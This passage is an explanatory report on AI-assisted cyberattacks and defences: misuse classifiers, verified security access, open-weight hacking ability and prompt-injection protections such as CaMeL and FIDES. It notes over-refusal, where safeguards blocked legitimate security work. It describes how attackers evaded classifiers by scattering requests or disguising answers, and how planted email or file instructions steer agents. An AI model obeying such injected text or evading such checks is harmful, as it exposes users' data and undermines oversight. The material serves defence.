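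Counting suspicious techniques is not enough, however. Guru and colleagues report that the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The group stood out because it had built software to make Claude carry out one stage of the attack after another. Anthropic is therefore developing signals to detect that kind of automation.

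An attacker can respond by spreading the work over several accounts or providers, or by using stolen keys.

### How well do classifiers work?

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the 2025 system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its practical use. Further tests showed that attackers could evade the input classifier by scattering a forbidden request through harmless text. They could also evade the output classifier, which checked the answer without the request, by having the model disguise its answer.

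These disguises made the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions on a difficult science test correctly, but its score fell to 49% with one such attack and 32.3% with another. An attacker who gets past a filter may therefore get worse advice, although the gap between the two scores suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

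Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It caught more attacks but cost 50% more than the older design, so the researchers put a cheaper filter in front of it. If the cheap filter costs a third as much as the main classifier and passes on 10% of the traffic, the total cost relative to running the main classifier on everything is:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

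The lightweight filter can raise many false alarms because it sends suspicious exchanges to the main classifier instead of refusing them. In the final system, this filter is a probe that flags about 5.5% of traffic for the main classifier. The system then combines the probe's score with the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination is more accurate than either alone.

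The researchers offered rewards to people who could break each system. Participants looked for a single method that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
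|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction, compares the final system with the exchange classifier; compared with the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the older design adds about 23% to the compute needed to run a model, as the 2025 system did, the final one adds less than 1%.

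The evidence on security is weaker because the counts are small. The final system had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which could be luck. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had eight in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate, which is better evidence that reading the request and answer together helps. But the protected models also differed, as did some of the questions and rewards.

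Participants in the reward programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that made it answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with the filter that uses little compute, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues also replayed about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. With a probe as the only filter, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so this figure is weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do than the live tests are.

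The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% of 2025. But its own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement probably came from something other than the new architecture, such as the choice of thresholds. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the share wrongly refused is below 0.05% overall. It may be much higher for customers who send many scientific requests, such as biologists, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

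Other providers use similar arrangements. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology and, if so, calls a second classifier that uses more compute. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* lists classifiers, protections within the model and closing malicious accounts as its measures for Gemini, but gives no figures on how well they work.

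Anthropic's tests covered weapons, and their results probably don't carry over to hacking, where many more of the requests are legitimate.

### The same request from attackers and defenders

Companies hire testers to attack their servers, and programmers may need a working exploit to find out how serious a reported flaw is. The calculation above fails in such cases because a hired tester sends much the same requests as a criminal. Even a hundred requests would barely change the odds that the sender is one rather than the other.

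Anthropic always blocks work with little or no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware or copying data out of systems on a massive scale. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", such as exploiting flaws or developing attack tools, but lets verified defenders apply for an exemption.

The blocks interrupted legitimate work. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code had begun to refuse exploit development and vulnerability analysis tasks that had worked days before. If something earlier in a conversation had triggered the safeguard, even a simple follow-up could fail, and researchers had to start a new session. Checking whole conversations helps expose a harmful request split into several parts, but it can also make a harmless message look suspicious.

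### Verified access

Providers have responded by asking who the user is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safeguards on some of the company's strongest models for approved customers, at three levels:

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
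| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of power grids or interbank payment systems | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Individuals need a government-issued identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. To get Red Team Access, a testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least two certified testers, a company registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work. Some activities are forbidden at every level, including extortion, anything with a stated malicious purpose, and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system to make it unavailable.

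OpenAI has a similar scheme. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that the company limited the release of GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security tasks, to vetted participants in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

Verification makes it harder and riskier to claim falsely that an attack is authorised work. The amateur who broke into 14 companies only had to type that the work was authorised, whereas an applicant for verification has to attach a real identity to that claim. Anthropic also normally keeps records of what approved users do.

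Security researchers have criticised the arrangement as both too strict and too lax. Blocked sessions waste legitimate users' time, and Anthropic concedes that even approved customers may be refused permitted work. Graham Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being approved within days and then finding that the remaining controls seemed "more of a suggestion to not write ransomware". Both complaints can be right, since a filter may block many honest users and still miss a careful criminal.

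AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, defends combining an automatic filter with a review of the person. It argues that a fast filter has to err on the side of blocking, and that the slower review can then correct its mistakes. Its author's work on a worm, malware that spreads by itself, was blocked before approval and permitted afterwards, although the work had not changed. The review helps only people who can pass it. Independent researchers cannot apply for Red Team Access, and a testing firm needs separate approval before it uses its access for clients.

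Some organisations may not qualify. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives several reasons, including the risk that a government could force an organisation to share its access. It also says Anthropic will be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Approved accounts are also more valuable to thieves than ordinary ones. Red Team and Specialized customers must use phishing-resistant login methods and are not allowed to use API keys, and the same rules will apply to Defense Access from 15 December 2026. These requirements address the theft of API keys seen in real intrusions, but they can't stop an approved employee from misusing their access.

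### Can attackers go elsewhere?

The most serious objection to these safeguards is that they inconvenience honest users while attackers switch to another model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight alternatives, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models are much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder.

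An attacker doesn't need the best model for every target. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in one of ten attempts. If that rate held, ten independent attempts would give an attacker about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to the many small, poorly protected companies.

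Criminals who prefer a commercial model can steal a key, as several did in the cases described earlier, or buy access from someone else. Sellers on criminal marketplaces presented a service called Xanthorox as an independent model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial models (Hultquist, 2026, *Cloud CISO Perspectives*). Buyers of such a service don't need to know how to jailbreak a model or have an account with its provider.

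Before releasing its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot tried to limit what the model could do by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company cut security-related data from two stages of training but kept general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model had the source code, a short hint and three attempts to run code of its choice.

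| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that cutting the model's hacking skills doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, released three months earlier. A jailbreak can't restore the missing ability, because there is no refusal to overcome, but someone with the weights could train the model on hacking material again.

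Moonshot argues that open models should not push the limit of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open access also helps defenders, for instance when they check old software that rarely gets a security review. Under the first argument, the permitted level of hacking ability rises whenever another company releases a stronger model.

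### What delay, cost and detection are worth

Even temporary safeguards can help by giving defenders time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI's conclusion that cyber defenders "have a short window to prepare" before today's strongest abilities become available without the same safeguards. If verified defenders can use a stronger model months before criminals get an equivalent one, they can find and fix flaws first. This only helps if companies install the fixes, and many of the intrusions described earlier exploited flaws that already had a fix.

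The difference in ability can also be large. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web scripts in Chrome, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest models did so on 20 flaws on average. K3.1 Pro has since narrowed the gap, but Moonshot used a different test, so the amount is unknown. An attacker who had to switch from a leading model to K3 in July would have lost a lot of ability to develop difficult exploits, but probably almost none to write phishing emails.

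Xanthorox's operators could have used an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but they built their product on commercial models, which suggests that they expected better results or less work. A business built this way depends on providers that can close its accounts.

Attackers who use a commercial model also reveal their targets and tools to the provider, as the Iranian group did when it gave Gemini the address of its control server. The provider loses this evidence if they move to a model on their own hardware. Very strict blocking could therefore make some attackers harder to catch, particularly those who would have done nearly as well with an open model. A provider may do more good by investigating the account behind a request that any open model could answer than by refusing the request.

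The displacement objection is therefore right about phishing and other routine tasks, but weaker for work that only the strongest models do well. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for some of that work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve the classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

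Johnson's article treats this pause and a separate six-week delay as the same event. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of building Anthropic's next model. The company wanted the time mainly to protect its model weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The two decisions are connected because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the provider's classifiers or account monitoring.

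The release pause shows that the low cost and good test results reported in January did not settle whether classifiers were adequate for stronger models. The pause also keeps those models from the general public, including the many users who would never misuse them. Meanwhile, attackers can still use the models that Anthropic and its competitors have already released.

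## What businesses can do to contain a manipulated model

A company that connects a model to its own systems can't control how well the provider's safeguards work, but it can limit the damage when they fail. According to SecurityBrief UK, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies to assume that hostile prompts will reach their systems, and to control which internal systems the model can access and which actions it can trigger. OWASP's advice, described earlier, is based on much the same assumption.

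Official bodies differ more on whether to use a model at all. As mentioned earlier, the NCSC advises against using one if the remaining risk is unacceptable. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from agencies in Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that companies consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. It also recommends starting with lower-risk tasks, according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. OWASP's list takes the application as given and ranks its risks.

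NIST attributes prompt injection to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, so a different architecture might help. But the NCSC's David C warned that no product or appliance can fully mitigate prompt injection, according to The Record.

### Controls that work whatever the model does

The coffee-machine company's rule against revealing other customers' data belongs in the application's code, not only in the system prompt. The software takes the customer's number from her login session and searches only her orders, whatever order number the model requests. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend this kind of check because it doesn't depend on the model following its instructions.

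Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. The company could replace the assistant's single service account with one account that reads orders and another that starts two approved scripts. The software can also limit the assistant to the tools each ticket needs. For example, the assistant doesn't need the replacement script if a customer only wants to know when her parcel will arrive.

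The software should treat all the model's output as untrusted. As described earlier, it can reject order numbers that contain anything except digits, and it can build web addresses itself. It should also encode the model's answers before showing them on a web page, so that the browser displays any code instead of running it. If the model writes whole database queries, the software can analyse each query's structure and allow only reads from a short list of tables.

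A sandbox limits the damage when a check fails. The company can run each maintenance script in an isolated environment that holds only the files for that job, and delete the environment afterwards. The environment should not contain the service account's password or have access to the rest of the network.

A company can also limit outgoing traffic by blocking all connections from the assistant's server except those to a few named destinations. This keeps the assistant away from internal administration pages as well. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the rules allow outgoing email, an attacker can still get data out in a plausible message. The company therefore needs separate rules for what information can be emailed to whom.

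### Can a filter find the injected instructions?

A company can also screen incoming text for instructions aimed at the model. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of doing this in a public contest. The 839 participants tried to make an email assistant send a message that its user had not asked for. They knew which defences were in place, got feedback on every attempt and faced no penalty for failing. They made 461,640 attempts in two phases.

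Three of the defences were detectors. A text classifier looked for the wording of an attack. A probe called TaskTracker compared a model's internal activations before and after it read the email, to detect whether the model's task had changed. The third detector was a language model prompted to judge whether the email contained an injection. A fourth defence, spotlighting, marked the email as data and told the assistant not to follow instructions in it.

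| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before first success | Working attacks detected, first phase | Working attacks detected, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60–68% | 43–49% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76–95% | 90–99.8% |
| Language-model judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported | Not a detector | Not a detector |
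| All four together | 17% | Not reported | 99.8% (detectors only) | Not reported |

The team figures come from one level of the first phase, in which GPT-4o-mini ran the assistant and the attacker had to steal a number from another email. The averages cover all levels but include only the teams that succeeded. The detection rates come from later reruns on attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool. The ranges cover different versions of a detector.

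Fewer than 1% of attempts in the first phase succeeded from start to finish, but a sixth of the teams that tried the level in the table beat all the defences combined. The success rate per team is more relevant to a persistent attacker. In the second phase, with improved defences, nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed several defences at once, so they could not tell which change mattered most.

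Newer models resist these attacks better, though not completely. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest without optimising them, 58% worked on GPT-4o and 23% on GPT-5 set to high reasoning. They then had a model write 500 new attacks based on the contest's successful techniques. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. They didn't revise the attacks that failed, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

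Defences that rely on training or detection have done badly in other adaptive tests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers beat one combination of two defences every time and 12 other defences about as easily.

A filter can still be worth having, because an attacker who must send 500 tickets to get one past the judge gives the company many chances to notice, provided that somebody looks at the blocked tickets. However, the judge costs much more to run than a text classifier. The detectors raised no false alarms on a set of artificial emails in the contest's reruns, but false alarms may be more common in practice because real business mail is full of instructions, most of them legitimate.

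### CaMeL: planning before reading

Some researchers have tried to make the attacker's wording irrelevant. In 2023 Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which gives one model the tools and has another read the untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this idea. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) and several other papers describe how it works.

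Suppose the warehouse manager at the coffee-machine company asks an internal assistant to find the delivery date in a pump supplier's latest email and send the date to the night shift.

1. A privileged model reads the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date and sends it to the night shift's address. It never sees the email.
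2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program.
3. At the extraction step, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's policy for that tool, and stops the call if they don't fit.

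If the supplier's email contains an instruction to send out the customer list, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it cannot send anything. The program has no step that fetches the customer list, and nothing in the email can add one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this control flow integrity, meaning that the plan alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions.

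The plan does not guarantee correct values. The email could make the quarantined model return a false date, or a misleading message instead of a date. The labels are meant to limit what such a value can do.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rules for labels in FIDES, a related design from Microsoft. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Anything derived from two documents may go only to people who may read both. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a sales report, the readers of a summary of both are:

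{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

A company can write policies based on labels that record where data came from and who may read it. For example, a policy may allow a payment only if the account number came from a trusted source, or a message only if its recipients are allowed to read everything in it. If the account number came from a stranger's invoice, the software blocks the payment or asks an employee to approve it.

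Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time. Its planner normally receives only a placeholder for untrusted text. It may open the text if it has to, but the software then treats the planner's context as untrusted and blocks consequential actions. The planner can also have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the text. An attacker can influence that answer but can't use it to pass new instructions to the planner, because it can only be "yes" or "no".

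According to Kolluri and colleagues, designs like these rule out indirect prompt injection if the company has labelled its data correctly and written the right policies. The designs also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and they do not cover jailbreaks or direct injection by the user. The guarantee is largely compatible with the NCSC's scepticism, because it covers one kind of attack under stated conditions, while the NCSC is describing the problem as a whole.

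### Security and lost work

Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data it reads. They combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran everything three times. They also tested RANDORI, their own successor to CaMeL.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
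|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 231 of 231 |
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 430 of 432 |
| CaMeL, no policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 357 of 357 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 432 of 432 |

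Most of CaMeL's protection in this test came from planning before reading. In about two thirds of the combinations, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never include. Turning on the policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The test had only 16 different tasks, so the completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more either way. Many of the attacked CaMeL runs also never finished. The difference between RANDORI and CaMeL without policy checks could be due to chance.

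FIDES also improves security but completes fewer tasks. Across the four parts of AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o and none on FIDES with policy checks. On a simple average of the four parts, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES 50%. A stronger reasoning model, o1, made better use of FIDES's tools and narrowed the gap.

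AgentDojo uses fixed attack texts. This would be a serious weakness in a test of filters, but it matters less here because rewording an email cannot add a step to a plan the model wrote before the email was fetched. A skilled attacker would instead look for gaps in the tracking.

### Gaps in the tracking, and later designs

Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's label tracking that can expose secrets. The interpreter updates a value's label only when the program changes that value, so a value that stays the same because of a secret can reveal the secret. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Each attempt's success or failure can reveal a yes-or-no fact.

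RANDORI runs the whole process, including retries, inside one tracked system. Its designers proved the tracking rules correct and checked the proof by computer. The agent first practises on artificial data, so errors in its program don't expose it to anything an attacker wrote. It may also mark particular untrusted data as acceptable, but only before it reads any real data.

Both successful attacks on RANDORI involved the same task, in which a user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file. Tracking sources cannot solve this, because the user explicitly told the agent to do what the file said. Removing the agent's ability to accept untrusted data stopped the attack, but reduced task completion from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

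*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026), a formal analysis, shows why separating the models isn't enough. If the quarantined model reads a stranger's email together with private notes, the email can make it copy the notes into a reply the plan was already going to send. Labels on the notes can stop this, but if they track only the data and not which branch of the plan ran, a yes-or-no fact can still leak.

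Other successors try to extend the approach to more kinds of work:

- *SPA* (2026) keeps labels on stored data from one request to the next. This matters for assistants with a memory, where planted text may have no effect until a later request.
- *Twin Agent* (2026) has one agent explore the untrusted material and pass short hints to a second agent that can act. It preserves much of the original agent's usefulness but offers no formal guarantee.
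- CaMeL-NOVA, by Foerster and colleagues, works with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Its planner writes a program with many branches for things that might appear, such as a cookie notice.

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts per task. With one attempt, it completed 28% of the same tasks. A deceptive page can also steer the agent into the wrong branch of its own plan, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice.

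CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. The version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it calls the planner at every step and sends it the full history each time.

### Human approval

Many agents require a person's approval before any consequential action. This can stop an attack that every other control has missed, but only if the person examines the request. If nearly all requests are harmless, people start to approve them without reading them, which researchers call confirmation fatigue.

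Suppose the coffee-machine company receives 400 tickets a day, each leading to two actions that need approval. At 20 seconds each, the approvals would take an employee almost four and a half hours a day. If the company's rules settled all but 5% of the actions, the employee would have 40 decisions left to make. These would take about 13 minutes at the same pace, so the employee could spend longer on each.

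Data tracking can reduce the number of approval requests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that an agent completed. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. FIDES needed 19, because it asked only when an action broke a policy. PRUDENTIA, the researchers' successor to FIDES, needed about 17 and completed 59% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24% for the ordinary agent. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES.

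PRUDENTIA's planner has access to the policies, so it can search for a way to do the task without breaking them. It can also request that a person confirm a document is trustworthy, instead of approving each action that follows from it. For a to-do list with ten items, that means one request instead of ten. But the person has to check the whole list, because a planted eleventh item would be approved too.

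The study assumes that people approve every legitimate action and stop every attack, so it shows how many approval requests a company can avoid, but not how well tired employees answer the rest. The coding assistants that hid a file's true destination show that the wording of a request also matters. For an email, the approval screen should show the real recipient, the full text and the source of each part. Ordinary software should fill in these details, because a manipulated model could write a misleading summary.

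### Logging and a tested shutdown

If an attack gets through, the company has to find out what happened. A useful log records the ticket, the passages the software retrieved, every tool call with its values, the result of each check and the name of anyone who approved an action. The assistant's own summary is not enough, since a manipulated model may leave things out. The assistant's service account should be able to add entries to the log but not change existing ones.

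Someone also has to read the log or set alerts for patterns such as one customer asking for hundreds of order numbers. The joint guidance from the five countries calls for this kind of ongoing monitoring.

The company should shut the assistant down by cancelling its credentials and stopping its queued emails and scripts. Telling the model to stop is unreliable, because the attack may have affected how it treats instructions. Staff should practise the shutdown on a working day, partly to find out whether they can answer tickets by hand while the assistant is off. Before restarting it, they have to remove the planted text from old tickets and any memory the assistant keeps, or the attack may begin again.

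### The protected support assistant

CaMeL relies on the user being trustworthy, so it doesn't directly fit the coffee-machine company's support desk, where the user is a stranger who opened a ticket. If the privileged model planned from the ticket, the stranger would control the plan.

The company can solve this by writing the plans itself, as ordinary programs. A quarantined model reads the ticket and picks a category from a short list, such as a delivery question, a damaged machine or "other". FIDES allows a similar choice from a fixed list. Software then runs the program for that category, or sends the ticket to an employee if the category is "other". A customer who manipulates the choice can only start a process that she could have requested honestly.

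A quarantined model also drafts the reply. It receives the ticket, the customer's own orders and help articles that employees wrote. It doesn't receive other customers' tickets or the staff's private notes, so it can't reveal them.

| Attack | What blocks it | Work the assistant can no longer do | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading another customer's record | The application and the database both limit the search to the logged-in customer's orders | Help people who can't log in or who write on a relative's behalf | Someone steals a customer's login, or the check has a bug |
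| Sending a fraudulent email | Mail goes only to the address on file for the ticket's customer, and links must be on a fixed list | Write to suppliers or new addresses, or send an unusual link | The text itself misleads the customer, for example with a false phone number |
| Starting an unwanted script | Only two scripts are available, and each checks who owns the order, its delivery status and earlier replacements | Run the other maintenance scripts or handle unusual repairs | A customer lies about a cracked tank, or an employee approves a bad exception |

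The measure in the first row also removes most opportunities to plant text that another customer's request could trigger, because the software no longer retrieves other customers' tickets. An attacker would have to get the text into a help article or the targeted customer's own records.

The protected assistant is noticeably less flexible than the original. If a customer asks two things in one ticket, it may deal with only one, and problems nobody anticipated have to wait for an employee. For a company that sells coffee machines, the added security is probably worth this inconvenience, because most tickets concern a few familiar problems and a leak of the whole customer database would cost far more than some extra staff time. The lost flexibility would matter more to a company whose requests are all different, which might do better with an assistant that only drafts answers for employees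 to send.

### Attacks that arrive from outside

None of these controls help when an outsider uses their own model to write a phishing email. The company then needs defences that work no matter who or what wrote the message.

Phishing-resistant login protects against stolen passwords. With a passkey or a physical security key, the employee's device holds a secret that it uses only for the website where she registered it. If the bookkeeper from the first section follows a link to a copy of the payroll provider's page, the address doesn't match, so the device gives the page nothing the attacker can use. A code sent by text message is weaker, because she could type it into the false page and the attacker could immediately enter it on the real one.

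This protection doesn't stop someone who copies the session cookie of a person who has already logged in. It is also only as strong as the procedure for recovering a lost account, which was the weak point in the Instagram attacks.

Sender authentication helps against forged addresses. A company can publish a DMARC policy, which tells other mail servers how to treat messages that falsely claim to come from its domain. Costa and colleagues note that servers can authenticate sender addresses this way, so an assistant could treat the address as trusted while still treating the message as untrusted. The coffee-machine company should apply the same check to emailed tickets, because researchers have fooled some support chatbots with a forged address.

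DMARC does not stop a criminal who registers a lookalike domain, takes over a real account or manipulates the company's own assistant. The safest check on payments is therefore outside email. If a supplier emails to say its bank details have changed, the bookkeeper should phone the supplier on a number the company already has, however convincing the message looks.
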